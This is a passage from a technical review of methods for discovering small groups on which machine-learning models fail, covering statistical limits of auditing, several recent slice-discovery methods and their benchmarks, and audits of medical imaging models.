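An auditor can also deal with multiple testing by searching for groups in one part of the data and testing them on another. Cherian and Candès suggest this when the family of possible groups is infinite. An auditor could fit a regression tree to one half, treat each leaf as a group, and test only those groups on the other half. The correction then depends on the number of candidates tested, not on the number of groups the search could have returned. This suits clustering methods, because nobody can count the groups they could have returned.

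In the running example, splitting the test set in half leaves only about five members of the failing group in each half. Suppose a method ranks all three-attribute groups by their errors in the first half and tests the top ten on the second. By chance, about 90 ordinary groups of five would have three or more errors in the first half, so the failing group would usually need at least four to make the top ten. It would have that many 19 percent of the time, and its chance of selection rises to about 21 percent if we include cases where it has three errors and gets in through a tie. It would then need three errors in the second half to pass a Bonferroni correction for ten candidates, which would happen about half the time. Overall, the method would detect the group about 11 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a search that uses all the data and corrects for every group.

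New data can help much more once a person has named a candidate group, because they can then collect examples of it directly. Plumb and colleagues did this with tench, gathering 40 web images for each setting. With 40 new examples of the failing group, five errors would be enough to confirm it, and a model with a 50 percent error rate on that group would almost certainly make that many. Collecting 40 by random sampling would take about 40,000 inputs. However, deliberately collected images may differ from the original ones in other ways, and this approach does not help with groups that the first search failed to suggest.

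Letting an auditor choose which examples to query does not remove the limit in general. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that, to be wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons, even such an auditor may need a number of queries that grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, up to a cap set by the complexity of the family being audited. This lower bound is for the hardest data distributions, so an auditor with a good guess about where the model fails could need far fewer queries.

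### When a group shows no failures

A model that makes no errors on a small group may still be unreliable there. If its true error rate on the group is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent examples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound, at 95 percent confidence, of about

$$p \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which researchers use in drug safety when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups defined by age or sex. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, because the approximation is rougher for smaller ones.

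If a model makes no errors on 10,000 test examples, the rule of three puts its overall error rate below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If ten of those examples come from a particular group, the same rule gives an upper bound of 30 percent for that group's error rate, and the exact calculation gives 26 percent. Showing that the group's error rate is below 5 percent would take about 60 examples from the group without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300. If the group makes up 1 in 1,000 examples, the full test set would need about 60,000 examples for the first and 300,000 for the second.

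The bound holds for a group chosen in advance. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula that allows other confidence levels. Dividing the 0.05 in that formula by the number of three-attribute groups, 79,040, gives a bound that holds for all of them at once and raises the 3 to about 14. A group with ten members and no errors could then have an error rate as high as 76 percent.

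Cherian and Candès give a more general method for bounding a model's performance on every group in a family simultaneously. Their first version adds the same margin to every group's estimate. It fails because the estimates for tiny groups swing so widely that the margin has to be huge for all groups, and the bootstrap cannot estimate it reliably. Their final version weights groups by size. For a group with a share $P$ of the data, with the settings they recommend, the margin is proportional to

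$$\frac{\max(P,\, p_*)^{3/2}}{P^2}.$$

Above the threshold $p_*$, the margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of group size, as an ordinary margin of error does. Below $p_*$, it widens much faster as groups get smaller. With $p_*$ at 1 percent, the value in their examples, the margin for a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 examples is 100 times as wide as for a group that makes up 1 in 100. An ordinary margin of error would be only about three times as wide. If the larger group had a margin of 2 points, the smaller group's would be 200 points, which is too wide to rule out any value.

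This result requires a bounded performance measure that varies within at least one group. The family of groups must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. Intervals and half-spaces meet this requirement. The guarantee again applies in the limit of large samples, where every fixed group eventually has plenty of members. In simulations with 100 or 200 examples, bounds meant to all hold at once 90 percent of the time did so in 81 to 87 percent of trials.

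### Why audits weight groups by size

Kearns and colleagues build group size into the definition of fairness itself. For a group $g$, let $\alpha(g)$ be its share of the population and $\beta(g)$ the difference between the classifier's acceptance rate in the group and overall. The classifier is fair to a tolerance $\gamma$ if every group in a chosen family satisfies

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma.$$

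A second version uses false positive rates, with $\alpha(g)$ counting only the members of the group whose correct label is negative. A version for false negatives works the same way and would apply to missed zebras.

Without the weighting, an audit would have to estimate rates in groups with hardly any members. Kearns and colleagues say statistical estimation requires allowances for both small groups and small gaps, and Hsu and colleagues call the weighting a concession to the inaccuracy of estimates on small groups. But the weighting also makes severe failures in rare groups count for little. A 10-point gap in a group of 5 percent gives a product of 0.005, while a 90-point gap in a group of 1 in 1,000 gives 0.0009. With a tolerance of 0.001, no group that rare can violate the criterion. A classifier can therefore pass even a perfectly executed audit of this kind and still have many narrow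 blindspots.

The weighting does let Kearns and colleagues prove that a large enough random sample estimates the product accurately for all groups at once. If the family of groups has bounded VC dimension, the number of examples needed grows roughly as that dimension divided by the square of the permitted error. The family must be restricted in some way because, as they point out, anyone could otherwise accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to exactly the people it misclassified.

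This guarantee is loose for rare groups. In the running example, the product would be about 0.00045, and one divided by its square is about 5 million, before any allowance for the complexity of the family. But by the earlier calculation, 30 members, or a test set of about 30,000, would usually be enough to detect the failure after a search over 79,040 groups. The general bound gives a number that is sufficient in every case it covers, so it can be far larger than the number needed to detect a severe failure in a known list of groups.

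### Whether a computer can search every group

Even with unlimited data, searching a rich family of groups may take too long. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a given family can, without assuming that any rule is perfect.

An auditor can look for groups that a classifier treats differently by trying to predict its decisions from the attributes that define the groups. If the classifier accepts half of all people but everyone in some group, then guessing "accepted" for members of the group and "rejected" for everyone else will be right more than half the time. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group that the classifier treats differently. For a group of 1 in 1,000, such a rule would be right only 50.1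 percent of the time, so the auditor would have to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points from chance.

Auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which is hard for many simple families of groups, so auditing those families is hard too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are some data distributions on which no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds for groups defined by combinations of any number of two-valued attributes and for groups on one side of a flat boundary (half-spaces).

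The theorem concerns worst cases and does not rule out searching short combinations of attributes. Checking 79,040 groups against 10,000 examples takes fewer than a billion simple comparisons, which is easy for an ordinary computer. For combinations of three attributes, the obstacle is usually too few examples rather than too little computing power. Kearns and colleagues point out that practitioners often solve learning problems that are hard in the worst case. In their experiments, they used regression as a heuristic to audit groups defined on 18 attributes of a dataset about communities and crime.

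A heuristic can find a failing group, but it cannot prove that none exists. Hsu and colleagues stress that regression gives no such guarantee, and they asked whether one is possible when the data are better behaved. They assumed that the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, and that learning with errors, a problem cryptographers widely believe to be hard, cannot be solved quickly. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any meaningful audit of general half-spaces. Even deciding whether an unfair half-space exists is computationally hard, although it can take fewer examples than identifying one.

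The proof uses a classifier whose decisions alternate in thin parallel stripes, with some noise. The direction of the stripes is secret. A half-space whose edge falls partway through a stripe has a slight excess of acceptances or rejections, but finding it requires finding the secret direction. There is no evidence that ordinary neural networks fail in patterns like this. The proof shows that a bell-shaped distribution does not guarantee a successful search, but typical blindspots may not be this hard to find.

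Hsu and colleagues also give an algorithm with a guarantee for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed permitted error. But they assume a standard Gaussian distribution, under which each of these groups contains exactly half of the population, so the guarantee does not cover rare groups. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness result to these centred half-spaces. The two results are compatible because the algorithm's running time can grow steeply as the permitted error shrinks. The 2026 paper also notes that researchers have made much more progress on families with few enough groups to check one by one.

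### The worst group of a given size

An auditor can avoid listing groups altogether by estimating how badly a model could do on any group above a minimum size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, choose a set of attributes $Z$, which can include continuous ones such as age, and a minimum share $\alpha$ of the population. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's expected loss for inputs with attributes $Z$. The worst possible group of size $\alpha$ consists of the inputs with the highest expected loss, so, leaving aside ties, the worst-case performance is the average over that tail:

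$$W_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(Z) \mid \mu(Z) \ge q_{1-\alpha}\right],$$

where $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the level of expected loss that a share $\alpha$ of inputs exceeds. Nobody observes $\mu(Z)$ directly. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the first model's loss from $Z$, and then correct the tail average for the second model's errors.

If $W_\alpha$ is acceptably low, every group that can be defined by $Z$ and has a share of at least $\alpha$ also has an acceptable average loss. An auditor therefore doesn't need to test each combination of attributes separately. An auditor can also look for the smallest share at which the worst case is still acceptable, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. Smaller groups have no guarantee. A high $W_\alpha$ is harder to interpret, because the inputs in the tail may have nothing in common except high loss, and so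 may not be a blindspot in the sense of a group that a person could name.

The choice of $\alpha$ limits what this method can do for rare groups. In an example about dosing the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues set it at 5 percent, the share of the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Their finite-sample bounds on the estimation error contain a factor of $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at 5 percent and 1,000 at 0.1 percent. The bounds assume that the loss has a fixed maximum and that the test data are independent of the training data. In one bound, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so keeping it constant for a group one-tenth the size requires 100 times as much data. In another, which is better suited to complex attributes such as image features, the same reduction in group size requires 10,000 times as much.

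These are upper bounds, so the actual error may be much smaller. A more favourable large-sample result in the same work implies that the error depends mainly on the number of examples in the tail, $\alpha n$, so a group one-tenth the size needs about ten times as much data, as in the simple counts above. But this result requires the second model's predictions of loss to become accurate for every value of $Z$, at a specified rate, as the data grow. With only ten examples from a rare group, the second model may have little chance of learning that the first one fails there.

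## Comparisons of newer methods, and what they show about small groups

Since 2023, researchers have changed how discovery methods form candidate groups, but their comparisons rarely show whether the changes help find small groups. Most comparisons report a single average over all the true groups in a test. Some of those groups are small, and readers can often work out their sizes from the published details.

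### Searching combinations of named attributes

Slice Finder (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) and SliceLine (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) do not use an embedding. They search tables in which every row already has named attributes and compute the model's error for combinations of those attributes, so they do not depend on a clustering algorithm to keep two groups apart. However, they need a rule for weighing a group's error against its size.

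A simple rule compares the group's average error $\bar e_S$ with the average error $\bar e$ over all $n$ rows, then subtracts a penalty that grows as the group $S$ gets smaller:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$ and 10,000 rows, a group of 100 rows with five times the average error scores $0.95 \times 4 - 0.05 \times 99$, or $-1.15$. A group of 1,000 rows with three times the average error scores 1.45 and ranks above it. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the scores are 2.97 and 1.89, so the smaller group ranks first. The penalty for small size can also exclude a group. If the average error rate is 5 percent, no group's error rate can exceed 20 times the average, so at $\alpha = 0.95$ a group needs at least 28 rows to score above zero, even if the model gets every row wrong.

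Photographs seldom come with named attributes. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) has GPT propose attributes, list the possible tags for each one, and tag every image. It then searches the combinations. Adding an attribute can never enlarge a group, so if fewer than ten images show "elephants with people", fewer than ten can show "elephants with people at night". HiBug2 therefore drops the first group without counting the second. It keeps searching within groups where the model does well, since the model might still fail on a narrower group inside.

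This search ran about 115 times as fast as checking every combination of three attributes separately, and about 510 times as fast for combinations of four. The study does not separately report how accurately the search finds failures with three or four attributes. The time saved is a small part of the total running time, because tagging the images typically takes over 95 percent of it.

The cutoff of ten images removes groups with little evidence, but it also makes discovery depend partly on chance. In a test set of 10,000, a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs will have fewer than ten members about 46 percent of the time.

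Of the remaining groups, HiBug2 reports those on which the model's average performance is more than 0.2 below its overall performance. It leaves out any group on which the model does better than on a broader group containing it. With three attributes, it reported 1,086 groups for a ResNet-18 that classified five kinds of bear. For the smallest of four models that estimate people's poses, it reported 11,357 groups from 7,057 images.

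Many of these groups must describe the same failures. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the bear classifier on 20 images of white teddy bears sitting down, and its accuracy on that group rose from 50 to 88 percent. Accuracy also rose from 84 to 86 percent on groups that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 83 to 79 percent on the other groups.

Other reported groups may have arisen by chance. Before any repair, the bear classifier was right 78 percent of the time. At that rate, its accuracy on ten randomly chosen images would be more than 20 points lower about 5 percent of the time, but on 50 images this would happen less than 0.1 percent of the time. A method that reports every group whose accuracy is a fixed amount below average therefore reports many more false groups among the small ones.

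### What the tags have to capture

Like any search over tags, HiBug2 can return "elephants with people" only if a tag records people, so its results depend heavily on which attributes GPT proposes. An earlier version of HiBug mostly described the main object in each picture. HiBug2 also covers the background and the image as a whole, and it prompts GPT to describe how pairs of images differ. The attributes that matter are not always obvious beforehand. For example, BLIP, a model trained on images and text, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

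Inconsistent tags can split a small group. The earlier version of HiBug2 sorted people's ages into overlapping categories that included "young", "teens" and "12". If it spread a failing group of 15 teenagers evenly across these three tags, each part would have five members, below HiBug2's cutoff.

Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags rarely change a group's average performance. This is reasonable for large groups, but the number of wrong tags depends on the size of the dataset as well as the group. Suppose ten of 10,000 images have some attribute, and the tagger finds all ten but also tags 1 percent of the others. The tagged group then has about 110 images, about 100 of them wrongly tagged. If the model is wrong on half of the real members and 5 percent of the wrongly tagged images, the group's error rate is about 9 percent, and the failure is hardly visible.

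A second attribute can reduce this problem. Suppose the ten images show elephants with people, and the dataset's labels reliably identify its 500 elephant images. The same tagger would then add only about five wrong images, because it could mistakenly tag only the other 490 elephant images. For a method that uses tags, a rare group defined by two attributes can therefore be easier to isolate than an equally rare group defined by one.

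Chen and colleagues also used the reported groups to choose new training images. The bear classifier's accuracy rose from 0.780 to 0.839, compared with 0.832 when the earlier version of HiBug chose the images and 0.817 when they were chosen at random. These figures are averages over the whole test set, so they do not show whether accuracy improved on small groups. HiBug2 can also suggest combinations of tags beyond those it found in the validation set. Performance on the suggested groups was between 7.6 and 64.6 percent lower than overall, depending on the task and on how the method made its suggestions.

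### Clustering only the mistakes

*CB-SLICE* also uses named concepts, but takes them from the model it examines. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "black bill" and then predict the label from those concepts alone. A person can change one predicted concept and see how the model's answer changes. If the model gives concept $i$ a probability $\hat c_i$, the method measures the concept's influence on the predicted label $\hat y$ as

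$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D\left(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\right) + \hat c_i\,D\left(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\right).$$

Here $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the predictions with the concept set to absent and present, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For each class, CB-SLICE keeps the ten concepts with the most influence on misclassified examples. It then clusters those examples with a mixture model, which it also trains to group examples that share both true and predicted concepts.

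The tests used four datasets, each with two true groups. Waterbirds places land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and MetaShift contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. The table shows the size of each dataset's smallest true group and the average precision-at-10 for networks that learned concepts and labels together.

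| Dataset | Smallest true group | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 50 of 598 (8.4%) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Waterbirds | 44 of 3,696 (1.2%) | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 182 of 19,867 (0.9%) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| MNIST-Sum | 25 of 3,775 (0.7%) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Domino scored highest on the dataset whose smallest group made up the largest share of the data, and lowest on the one where that share was smallest. CB-SLICE's scores show no such decline. The comparison covers four datasets that differ in many ways, so it cannot establish that rarity caused Domino's lower scores, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence from Domino's own benchmark.

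CB-SLICE's results on MNIST-Sum are among the better evidence that a method can find a group of a few dozen examples. Each of the two true groups had 25 members. The model got all of them wrong, and its accuracy on the other digit pairs implies about 73 more errors. CB-SLICE clusters only the errors, so it had to find the two groups among roughly 120 examples instead of 3,775. This raised each group's share from under 1 percent to about 20 percent, which greatly reduces a small cluster's disadvantage in a mixture model. The benefit would be smaller for a less severe failure. If the model had got half of each group right, only 12 or 13 members of each would have remained to cluster.

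The comparison with other methods is less convincing. For Domino and Spotlight, the researchers chose the number of candidates using a general measure of how well clusters separate. On the concept-based networks, this gave Domino between two and seven candidates and Spotlight two or three, while CB-SLICE had between seven and 16. Domino normally fits 25 clusters, and a small group is much less likely to get its own cluster when there are so few. The researchers also used the Spotlight implementation by Domino's developers, whose Spotlight scores d'Eon and colleagues had disputed.

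Domino's scores on Waterbirds vary widely between studies. *GH-ESD* quotes a precision-at-10 of 1.00 from earlier work, while *CB-SLICE* reran Domino on an ordinary network and got 0.53. The official Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, but mismatched birds were rare in the set used for the rerun. The rerun also limited Domino to four candidates. If the 1.00 score came from the official set, rarity could explain some of the difference.

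CB-SLICE also reports the share of each matching candidate that belongs to the true group. The measure divides by the candidate's size, so a candidate made up of only 12 images, all from a true group of 160, gets a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that the measure may favour many small groups over a few large ones, but they consider this desirable because a broad failure can contain several narrower ones. However, a method could score perfectly on both of their measures while leaving out most of a true group.

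When CB-SLICE ranks its candidates, it multiplies each score by

$$1 - e^{-N/\tau},$$

where $N$ is the candidate's effective size and $\tau$ is a setting. With $\tau = 20$, a group of five keeps 22 percent of its score and a group of 60 keeps 95 percent. Beyond that, extra members hardly matter, so the penalty is milder on medium-sized groups than PlaneSpot's ranking, in which the score keeps growing with size.

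CB-SLICE can also show that a particular combination is the problem. In MNIST-Sum, the network recognised each digit in a pair of twos correctly but still gave the wrong sum, because it had seen few such pairs in training. However, the method works only on concept bottleneck models, which may fail differently from the model someone wants to examine. On dogs indoors, the ordinary network was right 76 percent of the time, while the two concept-based networks were right 42 and 48 percent of the time. This higher failure rate probably made the concept-based networks' failures easier to find.

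### Fixing the size of a group in advance

Clustering tends to find compact groups only indirectly, as a result of how the algorithm fits the data. Yu and colleagues make compactness part of what their method, MCSD, maximises. It links each example to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding and gives each example $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. It then maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n,$$

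where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is one of $i$'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the links count. An example is more likely to join the candidate if the model does badly on it and several of its neighbours have already joined.

Yu and colleagues prove that the best solution always uses the full allowance of weight, so $\alpha$ fixes the size of the candidate. They set it at 5 percent for validation sets with fewer than 5,000 examples and 1 percent for larger ones. A set of 4,900 images therefore gives a candidate of 245 images, and a set of 5,100 gives one of 51. A blindspot of ten images could make up at most 4 percent of the first candidate and 20 percent of the second.

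Their tests on celebrity portraits show how much this setting matters. The classifier recognised 76.4 percent of people with blond hair. When Yu and colleagues varied the candidate's size, the classifier's accuracy on the group that MCSD found changed as follows.

| Size of candidate | Accuracy on the group | Links per member, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46.2% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 19.2% | 3.31 |
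| 5% | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 10% | 48.9% | 8.07 |
| 30% | 67.7% | 7.54 |

Yu and colleagues set the candidate's size to 5 percent of this category, and all the images they sampled from it showed men. The validation set had 3,056 portraits of people with blond hair, so the candidate contained about 153 images. *CB-SLICE* lists 182 men in this category, so the chosen size happened to be close to that of the failing group. At 0.5 percent, the candidate had only about 15 images, and the result was both less severe and less compact. MCSD trains a small network on the candidate's members to find similar images in the test set, and 15 may be too few for this.

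Unlike precision-at-10, average precision also counts images ranked below tenth. On Domino's benchmark, MCSD's average precision was 0.52 for rare groups and 0.38 for groups with noisy labels. Domino also scored higher on rare groups, at 0.38 against 0.31, while Spotlight and PlaneSpot scored lower on them. MCSD's good performance on rare groups therefore extends beyond the first ten images.

Yu and colleagues scored only the worst-performing group in each of these settings, because they had found that models performed better than average on some groups that the benchmark lists as failures. This avoids penalising a method for missing a failure that does not exist, but the failures that remain are more severe. The results do not separate groups of 1 percent from groups of 10 percent, or groups with one attribute from those with two.

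Yu and colleagues improved a classifier's accuracy on a small group by adding training images that matched the groups MCSD had found, including men with blond hair. Accuracy on the worst-off annotated group rose from 37.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with 42.4 percent when they added the same number of random images. Average accuracy barely changed, from 95.3 to 95.4 percent, so the improvement would not have been apparent from the average alone. They did not run the experiment with groups from other discovery methods.

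### Testing a stated hypothesis

Some narrow failures depend on how objects relate to each other. The separate tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" fit both a bicycle partly hidden by a person and a person partly hidden by a bicycle. *GH-ESD*, which finds failures in models that locate objects in images, instead describes each suspected failure with a phrase. A language model proposes some phrases from a description of the task and derives others from captions of sample images. A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each phrase, and a statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the fit improves.

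Scoring individual objects keeps the rest of the image from diluting a small failure. A photograph of a crowd may contain one partly hidden face that the detector misses and many that it finds. For faces partly hidden by objects, precision-at-10 was 0.80 when GH-ESD scored each face and 0.60 when it scored whole images.

The researchers built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images. Three specialists defined 21 groups of detection errors, and annotators found the members of each group. GH-ESD had an average precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. For groups with fewer than ten members, the measure uses the group's actual size instead of ten, so the smallest groups are not automatically penalised. The researchers also replaced every prediction outside the 21 groups with the correct answer, so the only errors left were those in the groups. The supplement lists the score and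 number of examples for each group, but the researchers do not analyse whether smaller groups scored worse.

GH-ESD reported 102 groups on this benchmark and HiBug2 reported 3,666, of which 2,770 combined three attributes. GH-ESD's groups covered 90 percent of the true groups, compared with 71 percent for HiBug2's. Of the groups each method reported, 74 percent of GH-ESD's were relevant and 36 percent of HiBug2's were. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the relevance and also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured their wording.

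Testing fewer hypotheses makes failures in small groups easier to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for 102 hypotheses fixed in advance, the chance of detecting the failing group of ten in the earlier example would be 62 percent, compared with 38 percent for 3,666 combinations. This gain depends on the list including the right hypothesis. Phrases based on the task description alone gave a precision-at-10 of 0.62, and phrases based on the captions alone gave 0.21, so most of the performance came from the language model's prior knowledge of likely failures. The model would be least likely to propose an unusual, narrow blindspot.

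GH-ESD's main test sorts the objects that match a phrase by their match scores, slides a window over them, and fits a line relating score to error in each window. It keeps the phrase if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2, and ignores windows with fewer than about five objects. The test does not use a Bonferroni correction, and a window of five objects could easily pass by chance. If the scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the model gets only the last object wrong, the slope is 2, ten times the threshold. With an overall error rate of 5 percent, about 9 percent of such windows would pass.

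The researchers also tried a stricter test, which requires a strong rank correlation and a p-value below 0.05. A group of five objects, each scored only as right or wrong, cannot pass this test whatever the pattern of errors. The two tests performed about equally well on the benchmark overall, with F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.78, but they could treat the smallest groups very differently. In one case, GH-ESD proposed "cars occluded severely by trees" but had too few examples to reach a conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that statistical analysis may miss failures that are underrepresented in the data.

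### Asking people which errors belong together

A person can sometimes recognise a pattern that neither an embedding nor a list of tags captures. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 answering that Montreal is further north than London. A person might suspect that the model confuses colder places with more northerly ones. An algorithm could then look for other errors that might fit this pattern, such as a wrong answer about whether Paris is north of Ulaanbaatar, and show them to the person to confirm. Each judgement improves a classifier that predicts which examples belong to the group.

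Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments, representing each comment by the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. The groups included comments that mention women or Christians and comments that other readers had marked with reactions such as "disagree". The algorithm mostly did best when it requested labels for the comments it classified with the least confidence. For the "disagree" group, the best classifier reached 85.8 percent accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels. A few hundred labels were enough to identify some identity groups, but classifiers for some reaction groups hardly improved with fewer than 1,000.

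Accuracy is a poor measure for rare groups. If a group makes up 1 percent of the comments, a classifier that assigns no comments to it is still 99 percent accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that their groups differ in size, but they do not analyse the effect of size or compare their approach with other discovery methods.

Their approach also starts from a small set of examples whose group membership is already known. For a group of 1 in 1,000, a random set of 250 examples would contain no members 78 percent of the time, leaving the algorithm with none to start from. Searching only among the model's errors would improve the odds, but someone would still have to notice the first few members and suspect that they belong together, which is much of what a discovery method is supposed to do.

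### Where small groups can still get lost

Each of these methods avoids some of the losses in the older procedure, but a small group can still drop out at another step.

| Method | What it improves | Where a small group can still drop out |
|---|---|---|
| HiBug2 | Keeps groups with different tags apart | Missing or wrong tags, the ten-image cutoff, or a list of thousands |
| CB-SLICE | Stops correct predictions from outnumbering a small group during clustering | A missing concept, or too few errors to form a cluster |
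| MCSD | Searches directly for groups that are compact and have high loss | A candidate size much larger than the group |
| GH-ESD | Tests fewer groups and can express relations between objects | A hypothesis that nobody proposes, or too few examples to test it |
| Active slice discovery | Lets a person define what the errors have in common | No known members to start from |

Several of these losses depend on choices the user can change. A user could run MCSD at several sizes or lower HiBug2's cutoff, but would get more false candidates. A missing concept is harder to deal with because the output doesn't show that it is missing.

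Existing benchmarks could show more about the effect of group size than researchers have reported. The public version of Domino's benchmark includes 118 settings with rare groups, which make up 1 to 10 percent of a class. Plotting each method's score against that percentage would require no new models or data. The groups also differ in how often the model fails on them, so the analysis would need to compare groups with similar error rates to isolate the effect of size.

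## Failures nobody planted: medical audits and tests with people

Researchers planted most of the failures in the benchmarks so far, so they knew which blindspots a method should find. When a model is trained in the ordinary way, they have to judge each candidate group without knowing the true blindspots. Studies of such models can still show what discovery methods return in practice and whether people draw the right conclusions from it. Many of these studies concern medical imaging, where a rare subset of patients may be the one most at risk.

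### Hidden stratification in 2019

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for labelled classes that contain unrecognised subsets. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in density and location. The paper described three ways to measure a model's performance on such subsets.

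In schema completion, a specialist lists the subsets in advance and labels the test images accordingly, so this reveals failures only in subsets the specialist thinks of. In error auditing, a specialist looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. This requires no list, but someone has to notice the pattern, and the researchers were particularly concerned about subsets that are rare but often misclassified. The third method, algorithmic measurement, clusters the images and compares error rates between clusters.

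A radiologist labelled subsets in three collections of X-rays. For hip fractures, the table gives the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects. For the other two collections, it gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Condition | Subset | Share of positive cases | Result in subset | Overall result |
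|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Cervical | 13% (81 cases) | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Subtle | 6% (38 cases) | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Subtrochanteric | 5% (29 cases) | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Limb abnormality | Metal hardware | 11% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Limb abnormality | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Collapsed lung | With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung | Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.87 |

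The researchers report differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets. They list low prevalence as one contributing cause, along with inaccurate labels, subtle visual signs and misleading correlations. The hip results partly fit this account, because the model was significantly worse on both cervical and subtle fractures. But it did better on subtrochanteric fractures than on cervical ones, even though the subtrochanteric fractures were rarer, and their 29 cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. On limb X-rays, the model did far better on metal, the smallest of the three labelled subsets, than on degenerative joint disease, the largest. Metal is easy to see, and the training labels marked only about 60 percent of degenerative joint disease as abnormal.

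The hip data also show how little evidence a discovery method might have. The model missed about 12 of the 643 fractures, and about seven of the missed fractures were cervical. Those few misses were enough to establish a significant difference once a radiologist had labelled the cervical fractures, but an algorithm without the labels would have had to recognise what they had in common.

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem mentioned earlier through error auditing, which meant reviewing the model's mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. When it did report a collapsed lung, it was right 90 percent of the time if there was a drain and 60 percent if there wasn't.

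For algorithmic measurement, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres, to the model's embedding. They tried two to five clusters, considered only those with more than 100 images, and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. For collapsed lungs, 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84 percent in the low-error cluster. The clusters hardly differed on the limb X-rays, where 29 and 26 percent of images showed hardware, and 12 and 8 percent showed degenerative disease.

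Clustering therefore revealed a subset that made up a fifth of its class and lacked a conspicuous object. The study reports no clustering results for hip fractures, but the same rule could not have returned the cervical or the subtle fractures as their own cluster, because each subset has fewer than 100 cases.

### Recent audits of chest and skin images

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, the 2025 study that added artificial marks to X-rays, also examined two models on unaltered images. One detected enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and the other detected malignant skin lesions. The study used a version of Domino that ignores the true labels, so that a hospital could apply it to new, unlabelled images. This version clusters images by their CLIP embedding and the model's prediction, and it formed 15 groups in every experiment.

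In one group of skin lesions, the model's accuracy was 5 percent. The group contained 738 images, about 1 percent of the test set, with 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones. The model must have wrongly classified at least 680 or so of the benign lesions as malignant. The accuracy figure is almost no help in judging whether it recognised the malignant lesions, which were the more dangerous ones.

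The same team extended the chest X-ray audit in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), dividing 22,281 test images into 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, a wider spread than the 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and X-ray angle.

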